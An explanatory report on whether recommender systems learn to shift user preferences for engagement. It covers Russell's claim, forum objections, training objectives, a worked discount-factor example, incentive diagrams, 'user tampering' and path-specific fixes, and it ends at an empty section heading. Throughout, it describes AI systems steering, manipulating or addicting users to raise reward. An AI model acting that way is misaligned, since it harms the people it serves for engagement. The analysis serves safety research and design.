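# Whether deployed recommender systems act on incentives to change user preferences

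## The claim, the objection and the systems in question

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as videos on YouTube's homepage, posts in a Facebook feed, products on Amazon or songs on Spotify. It scores the items because there are too many for anyone to look through. On most large platforms the score depends mainly on engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Recommenders respond to what people like, but AI researchers have argued for some years over whether they also change what people like, and whether they do so because it increases engagement.

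The best-known version of the claim comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell wrote about the algorithms that select content on social media, which companies typically design to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. He argued that such an algorithm does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show users what they already like, because it can then show them items they will almost surely click. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and that moving users toward the extremes therefore raises click-through. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

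This is true of a working system only if four conditions hold. Predictable users must click more, and recommendations must be able to make users more predictable. The training method must credit the system for clicks that users make later, after they have changed. Training must also arrive at this strategy even though there are easier ways to raise clicks. Russell explained the point about later clicks in a World Economic Forum podcast recorded around the time of his BBC Reith Lectures. He described the algorithm as learning a policy, a rule for choosing the next item given the user's history, that maximizes the long-term rate of clicking.

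Russell has mostly been more guarded about the evidence than the book is. In the podcast he said that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies keep the data, and he called the available analyses suggestive but not conclusive. The *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee in July, bases the claim on theoretical analysis and simulations and says that outsiders cannot run the large experiments that would test it. The one paper it cites in support, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, says that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on AI that December, drops the caveat and says that recommenders learn to "manipulate humans and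 polarize societies", without mentioning simulations.

Zach Freitas-Groff had asked for the missing evidence in April 2021, in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, posted on a personal blog and on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Freitas-Groff (2021) granted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubted that any system was doing it yet. Freitas-Groff argued that making a person more predictable is hard, so whatever a recommender gained that way would be too small to distinguish from noise, and tiny compared with the gain from showing people things they already want to click.

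Freitas-Groff, commenting on the forum as zdgroff (2021), extended the argument. He argued that changing someone's preferences takes prolonged exposure, so a recommender has to get many clicks on the videos that cause the change. Those clicks should count for far more in its score than any difference in how the person behaves afterwards, so a system trained to raise its score would pursue the direct clicks. This is a good argument about which incentive usually dominates, but it allows exceptions. When two videos are about equally likely to be clicked today, even a small later gain could decide which one is recommended. The argument from noise is weaker, because Russell estimated in the podcast that social media produces trillions of events a week, and averaging over that many can reveal effects that no one could detect in a single user.

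Another commenter, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system that only predicts clicks will show it to them. Some of them will become more extreme and click on more of it, which leads the system to show them even more. Because this process would also produce radicalized users and extreme feeds, those outcomes alone are not evidence for Russell's mechanism. A commenter called nora defended Russell, arguing that the pressure toward the behaviour is strong if human preferences are malleable in this way and the algorithms are strong enough to detect it. She thought both conditions probably held, but neither side had data.

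Commenters in the thread also debated whether an algorithm can radicalize people "intentionally". SamClarke pointed out that the deployed model is whichever one did best in training, so if changing users is a good way to do well, intention doesn't matter. In reply, reallyeli dropped the word and asked whether training would have selected a different model if extreme content did not make people's views more predictable. The guess in the thread was no, because extreme content gets clicks in the short term anyway.

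That question separates two experiments that are easily confused. Freitas-Groff proposed exposing one group of people to a recommender and another group to none, then putting both in the same environment and seeing whether the first had become more predictable. reallyeli objected that a positive result would show that people had changed, but not why the algorithm showed them what it did. To test the algorithm's reason, reallyeli suggested giving it a choice between an item with a high chance of a click and an item with a lower chance that makes those who do click more polarized. An algorithm that picked the second would be giving up clicks now, presumably to get more later.

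### How a large recommender works

Whether training could favour such a choice depends on which part of the system learns, and from what. A platform's recommender is a chain of programs whose details the companies keep private. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the common design, based on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. An automatic moderation filter first removes items that break the platform's rules, and four more steps follow.

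The system first retrieves candidates. The pool can contain billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025). That is too many to examine closely, so a quick, rough method cuts the pool to perhaps 500. On a feed built around accounts the user follows, the candidates are mostly new posts from those accounts. Elsewhere, a small model often selects the candidates, and engineers sometimes train it to imitate the larger model used in the next step.

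Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is, in the current context, to like, comment on, share or otherwise engage with each candidate, and how long the user will look at it. The models learn from records of past engagement, and their objective, according to Thorburn and colleagues, is predictive accuracy.

A formula combines the predictions into one score. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on recommenders and authenticity, reproduces a simplified example:

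Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for probability, and the numbers in front are the ranking weights. Suppose one post has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share, while an otherwise identical post has 10% and 3%. Likes and shares add 0.30 to the first post's score and 0.40 to the second's, so the second ranks higher even though fewer people will like it. People often set the weights by hand and revise them as priorities change. Some companies, including Google and LinkedIn according to Thorburn and colleagues, instead let an algorithm choose the weights that do best on a single overall measure, such as how many users stay with the platform. Such a measure can reflect effects that no single click prediction takes into account.

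Finally, the system re-ranks the list. Scoring each item alone can fill the top of a feed with posts on the same topic, so further rules spread out topics and authors. For example, Instagram's Explore page penalizes successive posts from one account. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives a commercial reason for such rules, which is that less variety may be more engaging in the short term but spoil the platform for the user over time. Engineers can therefore make a recommender account for long-term effects by writing a rule, without the system learning to do so.

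### Three kinds of learner

The simplest learner in use is the supervised click predictor. Engineers train it on many logged cases, each recording a user, an item, the circumstances and what the user did, until its predicted probabilities match the outcomes. Training penalizes only wrong predictions. A separate rule, not the predictor, chooses what to show by sorting the items by score. Because the training target is today's click, it leaves out whether a video would make its viewer a much heavier user by next month.

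A contextual bandit picks an item using data about the user, observes the response and updates its estimates. It occasionally shows an item with an uncertain payoff to gather data on how people respond. It therefore learns from the results of its own choices, unlike a click predictor trained on old logs. But click predictors and bandits of this kind are both myopic, meaning that their training counts only the immediate response to each recommendation. When the same user returns the next day with changed tastes, the bandit treats the visit as a new case and does not attribute the change to yesterday's recommendation.

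Long-horizon reinforcement learning credits a recommendation with rewards that arrive later, whether in the same session or days afterwards. Companies have legitimate reasons to want this. A system that counts only immediate clicks ranks a misleading headline high, while one that counts return visits may learn to avoid it because it disappoints readers. But the same method also rewards a recommendation for changing the user into someone who clicks more. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a recommender that nudges people into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already put in. They note that no single recommendation could addict anyone, but a capable system that optimizes over many steps could try to addict a user gradually.

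Russell's account in the podcast, which refers to the long-term rate of clicking, describes long-horizon reinforcement learning. The simpler account on the forum describes a click predictor or a bandit. So the disagreement is partly about which kind of learner the platforms run. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described recommenders as traditionally myopic, with long-term optimization a growing trend.

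### What counts as a preference shift

Suppose a user who used to watch cooking videos now watches mostly chess. Perhaps she always liked chess and the recommender has only now detected it. Perhaps she had never heard of a particular chess channel, saw it once and kept going back. Or perhaps months of chess videos have given her a new taste. The click log looks much the same in all three cases. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, warn more generally that when a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes difficult to tell whether the system has learned about the users or the users have changed.

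Here, a preference shift is a change in what a user would choose from the same set of items, given the same information. If the woman would have picked chess over cooking a year ago, given both, then her preference has not shifted, even if her feed looks different because the system now knows more about her. Freitas-Groff insisted on holding the user's information fixed, using the example of a YouTube channel that a viewer has not seen before. Introducing the channel makes the viewer more likely to click on its later videos, and a recommender may well benefit from that, but the viewer has only learned that the channel exists.

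Tastes are easy to separate from information in chess but harder to separate in politics. On the forum, Ozzie Gooen asked whether a disagreement about abortion is one of taste or information, and the answer isn't obvious. Ashton and Franklin concede that researchers use the word "preference" for beliefs, moods and personality traits as well as for rankings of options. So when a study finds that political opinions changed, people may have changed what they believe, what they want, or both, and researchers need a careful design to tell which.

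A platform's audience can also change without any individual's preferences changing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a media outlet that publishes inflammatory material, which attracts people with extreme views and puts off moderates. The average user becomes more extreme, and perhaps easier to predict. Researchers cannot distinguish this from a preference shift using only aggregate figures on what a platform's users watch.

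When recommendations do shift preferences, the shift may be a means or a by-product. It is a means if training or selection rewarded the system for the later gain that the shift brings. It is a by-product if the system would have made the same recommendations even if they had left preferences unchanged. The question reallyeli asked about extreme content tests for this difference. Carroll and colleagues report a similar idea from research on what makes something an agent, in which a system counts as an agent if it would adapt its policy had its actions influenced the world differently.

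Russell uses the word "by-product" differently from this report. When asked in the podcast whether a human had built polarization into the algorithms, he called it a by-product, meaning that the companies had not intended it. In this report's terms, he still claims that the shift is a means. The shift counts as a means if training rewarded a policy for changing users, even if no engineer or executive wanted them to change.

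Whether the shift in preferences is a means of earning reward or a by-product may not matter much to the person whose tastes have changed, but it affects what to do about it. If the shift is a means, a training method that no longer rewards it should weaken it. If it is a by-product, there is no such reward to remove, and the recommendations will keep having their effect. Krueger and colleagues note that a system without an incentive to change people's preferences does not thereby have an incentive to preserve them.

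### Incentives present, revealed and pursued

"The algorithm has an incentive to change users" can mean several things, and Krueger and colleagues define terms to distinguish them. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. A learner pursues an incentive if it actually adopts the behaviour.

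In their recommender example, a system is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, and some types of user are harder to predict than others. The score would rise if the difficult users left, so there is an incentive to drive them away. This incentive is hidden from a myopic learner, which doesn't account for how its recommendations affect who stays. Suppose an outer loop, meaning any process that selects among trained models by their results, compares several copies of the system over a longer period and keeps the most accurate. It selects the copy that happened to lose its difficult users, so the incentive is revealed to the outer loop even though nobody changed the score. Even then, the system may not pursue it. Learning which recommendations drive people away may be too hard, or better predictions and changes in individual users' interests may raise the score more.

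In the forum argument, Freitas-Groff accepted that an incentive to make users predictable is present, but argued that current systems do not pursue it, because other gains far outweigh it. The simpler account makes a stronger objection, because if platforms only predict the next click, the incentive stays hidden from their systems. To answer both, a defender of Russell has to show that changing users would bring a gain, that a training method or an outer loop takes that gain into account, and that the system behaves accordingly. If a system has not changed its users, the incentive may be hidden from it, or it may have had too little data or capacity to exploit an incentive that a stronger successor would exploit.

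### When influence is manipulation

Russell and many others call what recommenders do manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reviewed the existing definitions, found no consensus, and grouped their elements under incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives and intent bear on whether the influence is a means or a by-product. Calling the influence manipulation mostly adds a judgement that it is hidden from the person, harms them, or is something they would not endorse on reflection.

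Each of these is in dispute. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a requirement, since someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence. Harm requires a view about which changes in a person are bad, and people will not generally agree on one for political opinions. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not, is too broad, because it would include a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn faster. Ashton and Franklin propose using meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A person can enjoy a kind of film and wish not to, and a recommender that strengthens the taste acts against that wish. Brown draws a similar line between what people want and what they reflectively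 want to want. But Ashton and Franklin admit that the platform could also change the meta-preferences. More recent work has not converged on a definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which deals with chatbots, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason, and a feed that slowly cultivates a taste for chess might do neither.

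Whether recommenders act on incentives to change preferences depends on three questions. The first is whether preferences shift, so that people who have used a recommender choose differently from the same items, with the same information, than they otherwise would have. The second is whether that shift raises the system's score, which may count clicks, hours or something else. Both could be true of a recommender that was never rewarded for changing anyone, so the third question is whether the system was selected for that gain, in training, in tuning or in the tests that decide which version goes live. This last question is the hardest to get evidence on.

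## What each training method rewards

Training can reward a recommender for changing people only if the score it maximizes includes what those people do afterwards. The three kinds of learner described above each optimize a formula short enough to check for this directly.

### Three objectives

Engineers train a click predictor by minimizing its average error over a log of past recommendations:

L(m) = average over the log of loss( m(x, a), y )

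Here x describes the user and the circumstances, a is the item, y is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, and m(x, a) is the model's predicted probability of a click. The loss is larger the further the prediction is from the outcome. Every x and y is already in the log when training starts, so adjusting the model changes only its predictions, and the loss does not depend on how users might change later.

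A contextual bandit maximizes the expected immediate reward:

J(π) = E[ r(x, π(x)) ]

Here π is the policy, r is the reward (for example, 1 for a click) and E is the average over the users who arrive. The formula takes the arriving users as given, so the reward for showing a video excludes any later clicks it causes.

Long-horizon reinforcement learning maximizes the discounted cumulative reward:

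J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The subscripts number the steps, and γ is the discount factor. Every reward after the first depends on the user's state after the earlier recommendations, so the sum includes the effect of today's recommendation on tomorrow's user, even though it has no separate term for changing people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. A system can therefore raise the total by satisfying existing preferences or by producing new ones that yield more clicks, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

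Click predictors influence people too, of course. When a system predicts that someone will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. Researchers call such predictions performative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the error of a newly deployed model m into two parts:

Risk(m, D(m)) = Risk(m, D(old)) + [ Risk(m, D(m)) − Risk(m, D(old)) ]

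D(old) is the data people generate under the current model, and D(m) is the data they would generate under the new one. The first term falls when the new model fits people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. The bracketed term falls when the new model moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering. Russell's claim concerns the bracketed term, but training on a fixed log minimizes only the first. This is still true of each run when a model is retrained weekly on fresh logs, although repeated retraining can move users in another way. How much a firm could gain from steering also depends on how far it can move its users. *Performative Power* (2022) shows that a firm with little power to do so cannot do better than ordinary supervised learning on the data it observes.

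### A worked example

Suppose a recommender chooses between two videos, A and B, each time a particular user opens the app. She clicks on A with probability 0.10, and seeing it doesn't change her preferences. She clicks on B with probability 0.06 at first, but each showing raises that probability by 0.01, whether or not she clicks.

A myopic learner always shows A, because 0.10 is more than 0.06. B never gets the showings that would make it the better choice.

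Over n showings, A gets 0.10n clicks on average. B gets 0.06n from its starting appeal plus 0.01 × (0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) from the growth in that appeal, for a total of 0.06n + 0.005n(n − 1). The totals are equal at nine showings, and B is ahead from the tenth.

| Showings counted | Expected clicks, always A | Expected clicks, always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
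| 10 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 3.10 |

Alternating between the videos doesn't help, because each showing of B makes later showings of B more valuable. The system does best if it either never shows B or keeps showing it once it starts.

With a discount factor γ and no fixed end, always showing A is worth 0.10/(1 − γ), and always showing B is worth 0.06/(1 − γ) + 0.01γ/(1 − γ)². B is worth more when 0.01γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 0.04, which is when γ exceeds 0.8. This ignores the limit of 1 on click probability, but B would need 94 showings to reach it, and at a discount factor of 0.8 rewards that far away count for almost nothing. A lower limit matters more. If B's click probability stops growing at 0.12, the break-even discount factor rises to about 0.885, and if it stops at 0.10, always showing B is never worth more than always showing A.

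A reinforcement learner with a discount factor of 0.7 shows A, as a bandit would, while the same algorithm with a discount factor of 0.9 shows B and cultivates a taste in the user. A company's use of reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that its recommender changes users' preferences. The outcome depends on how far ahead the training counts rewards, compared with how long a change in the user takes to increase those rewards.

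If B starts g below A and gains d per showing, B wins after more than 1 + 2g/d showings, or once the discount factor γ exceeds g/(g + d). If the gain falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the thresholds become 81 showings and a discount factor of about 0.976. These formulas quantify Freitas-Groff's objection and also the exception to it, in which the two videos start level, so g is zero and any weight on the future tips the choice to B.

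The effect of a discount factor depends on the time step it applies to. At 0.99 per recommendation, a click a thousand recommendations away has a weight of about 0.00004. At 0.99 per day, a click a hundred days away still has a weight of 0.37. If training adds up rewards only until the end of a session, it gives no weight to rewards that a change in the user's preferences produces next month, whatever the discount factor.

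Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of the break-even result in the 2024 paper. Their user has two possible sets of preferences, and the system can trigger a one-way switch between them. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, triggering the switch is optimal over a long enough horizon. In their example, a man who hates conspiracy theories rates his first exposure to them at −100 but, once converted, rates each further exposure at +100. Converting him produces a net gain in total reward from the third step.

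Shorter horizons are not always safer. A short horizon removes the incentive for influence that raises reward only later, but it still rewards influence that works immediately, and the learner doesn't account for any later loss of reward that this influence causes. Misleading headlines are an example. Carroll and colleagues model them with a user who becomes disillusioned by clickbait and responds less to everything afterwards.

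### Causal influence diagrams

Real recommenders have many more parts than an example with two videos and one click rate, so it's easy to lose track of what an objective rewards. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to check using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show the system's decision as a square, its rewards as diamonds and other relevant variables as circles. An arrow from one to another means that the first causally affects the second.

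The diagram helps identify what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. A system has one over a variable X if its decision's effect on X matters to the reward, apart from the decision's other effects. Formally, let U be the total reward, and let U(X_d) be the reward when X takes the value it would have had under some decision d while everything else stays as it was. The incentive exists if the expected values of U and U(X_d) differ for every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to a reward.

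In the worked example, showing B affects the user's taste for B, which affects her later clicks. Those clicks affect the reward only if the training objective counts them. Under the bandit's objective, the decision still affects her taste tomorrow, but that taste can't affect today's click, so the bandit has no incentive to change it. When a click predictor is trained on an old log, its predictions don't affect any user.

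Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a recommender that chooses a series of posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to influence those opinions. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The separate model's predictions must not reflect the effect of earlier posts, so they propose training it to predict how each post would do if the user saw it alone.

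This method identifies only where an incentive could exist. The diagram for the worked example is identical at discount factors of 0.7 and 0.9, though B is worth showing only at 0.9. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives, and that the analyst must already know what causes what.

Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" more broadly in the 2024 paper. They say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. In this report's terms, that covers shifts as a by-product as well as shifts as a means. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded only for making random choices. Random recommendations may well change people, so they count this as an incentive for influence. Everitt and colleagues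 would see no control incentive, since the reward doesn't depend on the people. Proving that a recommender has an influence incentive in the broad sense therefore doesn't support Russell's claim about why it acts as it does.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies these diagrams to designs common in research on reinforcement learning for recommendation. Such a system typically records recent behaviour, such as the user's clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day, but does not explicitly represent the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because she saw friends in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical,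 yet the first is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An accurate diagram must therefore include the user's hidden interests, which affect future clicks. Recommendations can also affect those interests, so the diagram contains a path from recommendation through interests to reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call the deliberate use of this chain user tampering, and they define two versions of it.

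- Tampering is *learnable* for a system if the system can influence the user's hidden interests and doing so would raise its expected reward.
- A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made had the same training taken place in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

Roughly, the first corresponds to what Krueger and colleagues call a revealed incentive and the second to a pursued one. Much of the public argument conflates the two. A diagram or a break-even calculation can show that a system could learn to tamper, but only comparing the two worlds can show that it does. That comparison would give a definite answer to reallyeli's question on the forum, whether training would have selected a different model if extreme content didn't change people.

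For A and B, the test's result depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, training produces a policy that shows B to a new user, but in a world where B's click rate stays at 0.06 forever, the same training produces a policy that shows A. Because the two policies differ, this system exploits tampering. With a discount factor of 0.7, the policy shows A in both worlds, so the system does not exploit tampering. The test also handles a user who already loves B because a friend recommended it. Any sensible system shows her B in both worlds, so showing it is not evidence of tampering, even if it makes her fonder of B.

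The test can mislead because the two worlds also produce different training data. Suppose engineers train a click predictor on logs in which every user saw B thirteen times, and the predictor has no input for how often someone has seen it. The average click rate for B in those logs is 0.12, so the predictor ranks B above A even for a newcomer, whose real click rate for B is 0.06. In the world without effects, the average in the logs would be 0.06 and the predictor would choose A. The predictor therefore technically meets the definition of exploiting tampering, although its training never rewarded it for later clicks that resulted from showing B. To test for that kind of reward alone, the comparison would have to keep the training data otherwise alike, or give the model a record of each user's exposure.

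### Removing the reward that flows through changed preferences

Engineers can try to exclude the reward that a recommender gets by changing users' preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general method for protecting "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, where a good reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. The system scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action, while everything else responded to the action being scored.

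Suppose the user's taste for B is treated as delicate and showing A is the default. The system now values each of twenty showings of B at 0.06, because her taste would not have grown under the default. Each showing of A is worth 0.10, so the system shows A at every discount factor. It can still respond to changes in her taste that have other causes. If a friend gets her interested in B and her click rate for it rises to 0.12, the system uses 0.12 in its next decision and shows B.

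The designers have to choose how users' preferences develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulating a policy the designers trust, assuming some rule for how preferences drift on their own, and freezing preferences at their present values. Simulating a trusted policy is the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the users.

By design, the path-specific system earns less reward than the ordinary one. Over twenty showings, it gets 2.00 expected clicks instead of 3.10. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same tradeoff with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route earns 10 points but a person is standing on it, and the long route earns 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, while the path-specific agent takes the long route. They consider the lower score correct because the reward function never covered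 everything the designers cared about.

A platform might object that the path-specific objective gives a system no credit for changes in taste that users may welcome, such as learning to like opera from a music service. The objective can also miss harm. Carroll and colleagues group it with other objectives based on how preferences would have developed naturally, and they apply one of this kind to their clickbait example. The resulting system recommends clickbait every time, because the objective ignores the user's disillusionment along with every other change in her. Designers could avoid this by treating tastes as delicate while still counting changes in the user's trust in the platform. Farquhar and colleagues do something similar in their own simulation, where the system is allowed to influence users' loyalty. But someone would then have to decide which changes count as taste and which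 as trust.

Measuring the objective is harder, because it requires the clicks of a user whose preferences followed one history while the rest of her circumstances followed another, and no such user exists. Farquhar and colleagues state that beyond a single step, no experiment can identify this quantity without further assumptions, so in practice it has to come from a model. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related difficulty with the redesign by Everitt and colleagues. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a system that relies on an outdated model of her will serve her poorly. To update the model properly, the company would have to distinguish changes caused by its recommendations from changes that would have happened anyway.

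Even a perfect version would not guarantee stable preferences, because a system without the incentive to change them can still do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news environment. It slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Random recommendations also caused drift, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender speeds this up by showing users the same topics more often.

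For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say the method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it much. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are influenced from many directions. They add that this stability could fail if the content someone finds most interesting is also the content that would radicalize them. This is the simpler explanation from the forum, and no change to how a system treats future rewards addresses it.

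### From an incentive to a learned strategy

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe learnability as necessary but not sufficient for tampering. They expect that an advanced reinforcement learner would probably learn to tamper, and a small one did in their simulation. Whether a deployed system does so depends on what it can learn from its training.

Noise is a weak obstacle because large platforms have so much data. An experiment run to the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) needs about 9,500 users in each of two groups to detect that showing B once raises the later click rate from 0.06 to 0.07. Detecting a rise to only 0.061 takes about 890,000 users in each group.

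Having the right data is harder. To learn that recommending B increases reward, a system needs data from people who have seen B often enough for their taste for it to grow. If a system makes 10% of its recommendations at random from 1,000 videos, a given video comes up by chance once in 10,000 recommendations, and practically nobody sees it ten times that way. If the system generalizes across 20 broad topics instead, a given topic comes up by chance once in 200 recommendations, and an active user could see it ten times after 2,000. Slow shifts towards a topic are therefore much easier to discover than shifts towards a particular item.

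Companies also train such systems on logs from earlier systems, where the old policy limits what the new one can learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), discussing a method from YouTube, notes that the logging policy must have given some probability to every video the new policy wants to try, since no reweighting can recover an outcome that nobody observed. If a strategy unfolds over weeks, the log must cover each stage. Many people in the logs have seen a lot of B, but mostly because they already liked it. A learner that attributes their enthusiasm to repeated showings will overestimate B's effect on a newcomer. And when a system does change people, its old data describes them less accurately. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how well models generalize when predictions change the people they concern,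 and finds a fundamental trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

What the system learns also depends on what it records about each user. If its inputs include how often she has seen and clicked on B, it can learn that she clicks on B more after seeing it more. If they don't, the outcome depends on the algorithm. Methods that add up the rewards that followed each recommendation can still credit B with the later clicks. Methods that estimate future rewards from the user's recorded state miss the change if that state looks the same before and after B is shown.

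But leaving things out of the record does not reliably make a system myopic. Krueger and colleagues built a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect and can't see its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. They trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and a discount factor of zero, so it should always have defected. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates just after cooperating, when its previous choice has raised the reward, and the algorithm attributed the higher reward to the current choice. The predictor that overrates B for newcomers makes the same kind of error. A discount factor of zero in a company's documentation is therefore good evidence of a myopic objective,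 but weaker evidence of myopic behaviour.

Whether a system gains by changing a user's preferences may depend most on what other ways it has to raise the reward. Suppose there is a third video, C, which the user clicks with probability 0.20 and which leaves her preferences unchanged. To beat C, B needs more than 29 showings, up from 9 to beat A, or a discount factor above about 0.933, up from 0.8. A platform choosing from billions of items will usually have something like C, so the better it is at finding what people already like, the further ahead it must look before changing their preferences earns more reward.

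But a large catalogue will also contain videos like D, which the user clicks with probability 0.25 from the start and likes a little more after each showing. A click predictor, a bandit and a long-horizon learner all recommend D, so all three change her taste by the same amount.

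## How retraining shifts preferences without planning

Companies repeatedly retrain click predictors on the behaviour of people whom earlier versions influenced. Each round only fits the latest data, but over many rounds the recommendations can change a person's tastes a great deal.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company retrains its click predictor every night. During the day, the current model scores candidate items and the system shows each user the ones with the highest scores. The user clicks on some, ignores others and never sees the lower-scoring items. The system logs every item it showed, along with the response. Overnight the company fits a new model to that log, and in the morning it replaces the old one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment with sleep reminders, describes recommenders as continually evolving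 because of this kind of retraining.

If yesterday's model scored cycling videos too low to show, the log has no responses to them that could correct the score. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on observed outcomes can introduce errors and undermine the usual guarantees that retraining converges. They propose training against the worst case within a plausible range for the missing outcomes, which limits how far the model can end up from the one full data would have produced.

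### Three changes that look alike in a log

Suppose 1,000 people see gardening videos. Half of them click 15% of the time and half 5%, so the average click rate is 10%. A year later, the logged average is 15%. The system may now show gardening videos only to the half who always liked them. In that case nobody has changed, but the system has a narrower model of the other half's interests because it no longer collects their responses to gardening videos. Alternatively, everyone's click rate may have risen by five percentage points, or the people who clicked 5% of the time may have left the platform.

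The click rate on gardening videos can rise because users in general come to like them more, because less interested users leave, or because the system targets the videos better. Only the first is a preference shift. An analyst can rule out departures by following the same users throughout. Distinguishing a change in taste from better targeting requires showing gardening videos to randomly chosen users at the start and again at the end, and ordinary logs rarely contain such a test.

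Targeting and retraining can change behaviour a great deal without changing tastes. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose liking for each item never changed. Users chose items based on the system's ranking and their own slightly incomplete knowledge of what they liked. The researchers measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, relative to the overlap under an ideal system that knew everyone's true tastes. When the system trained only once, the overlap rose a little and then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing, but users did not enjoy their choices more. This happened with every method except random recommendation, even though ten new items arrived at each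 step. A viewing history that narrows over time is therefore weak evidence that the viewer's tastes have narrowed.

*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) proves more generally that any pattern of choices could come from people with fixed but varied preferences, provided the platform decides which people see which options. In the paper's example, a food-ordering platform adds a new restaurant only to the feeds of users who have ordered sushi. A record of what people saw and chose therefore can't establish on its own that anyone's preferences changed.

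Even with a platform's own data, researchers still face the problem of separating tastes that people acquired by watching from tastes they had all along. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which studies Netflix, traces this problem to work by the economist James Heckman in 1981. Its model tracks how preferences evolve but does not try to separate the two kinds of taste. Other work counts any change in behaviour as drift. *MEMOIR* (2026) computes a "drift score" from Amazon reviews, based on how much a person's product categories and average ratings vary between periods and how many items are new to them. A parent who began reviewing different products because their child had outgrown picture books would score high.

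People may also be finding out what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who infer their own fixed tastes from experience. If the things they try always come bundled together, they can't tell which part they enjoy. Their evaluations then shift as though their preferences were changing, although this counts as learning under the definition used here.

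The mix of users can be just as misleading. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026), people choose between platforms based partly on fixed loyalty and partly on how well each platform's model predicts them. A platform that serves one group badly tends to lose those users and their data, so its next model learns from the users who remain.

### Two topics and a greedy system

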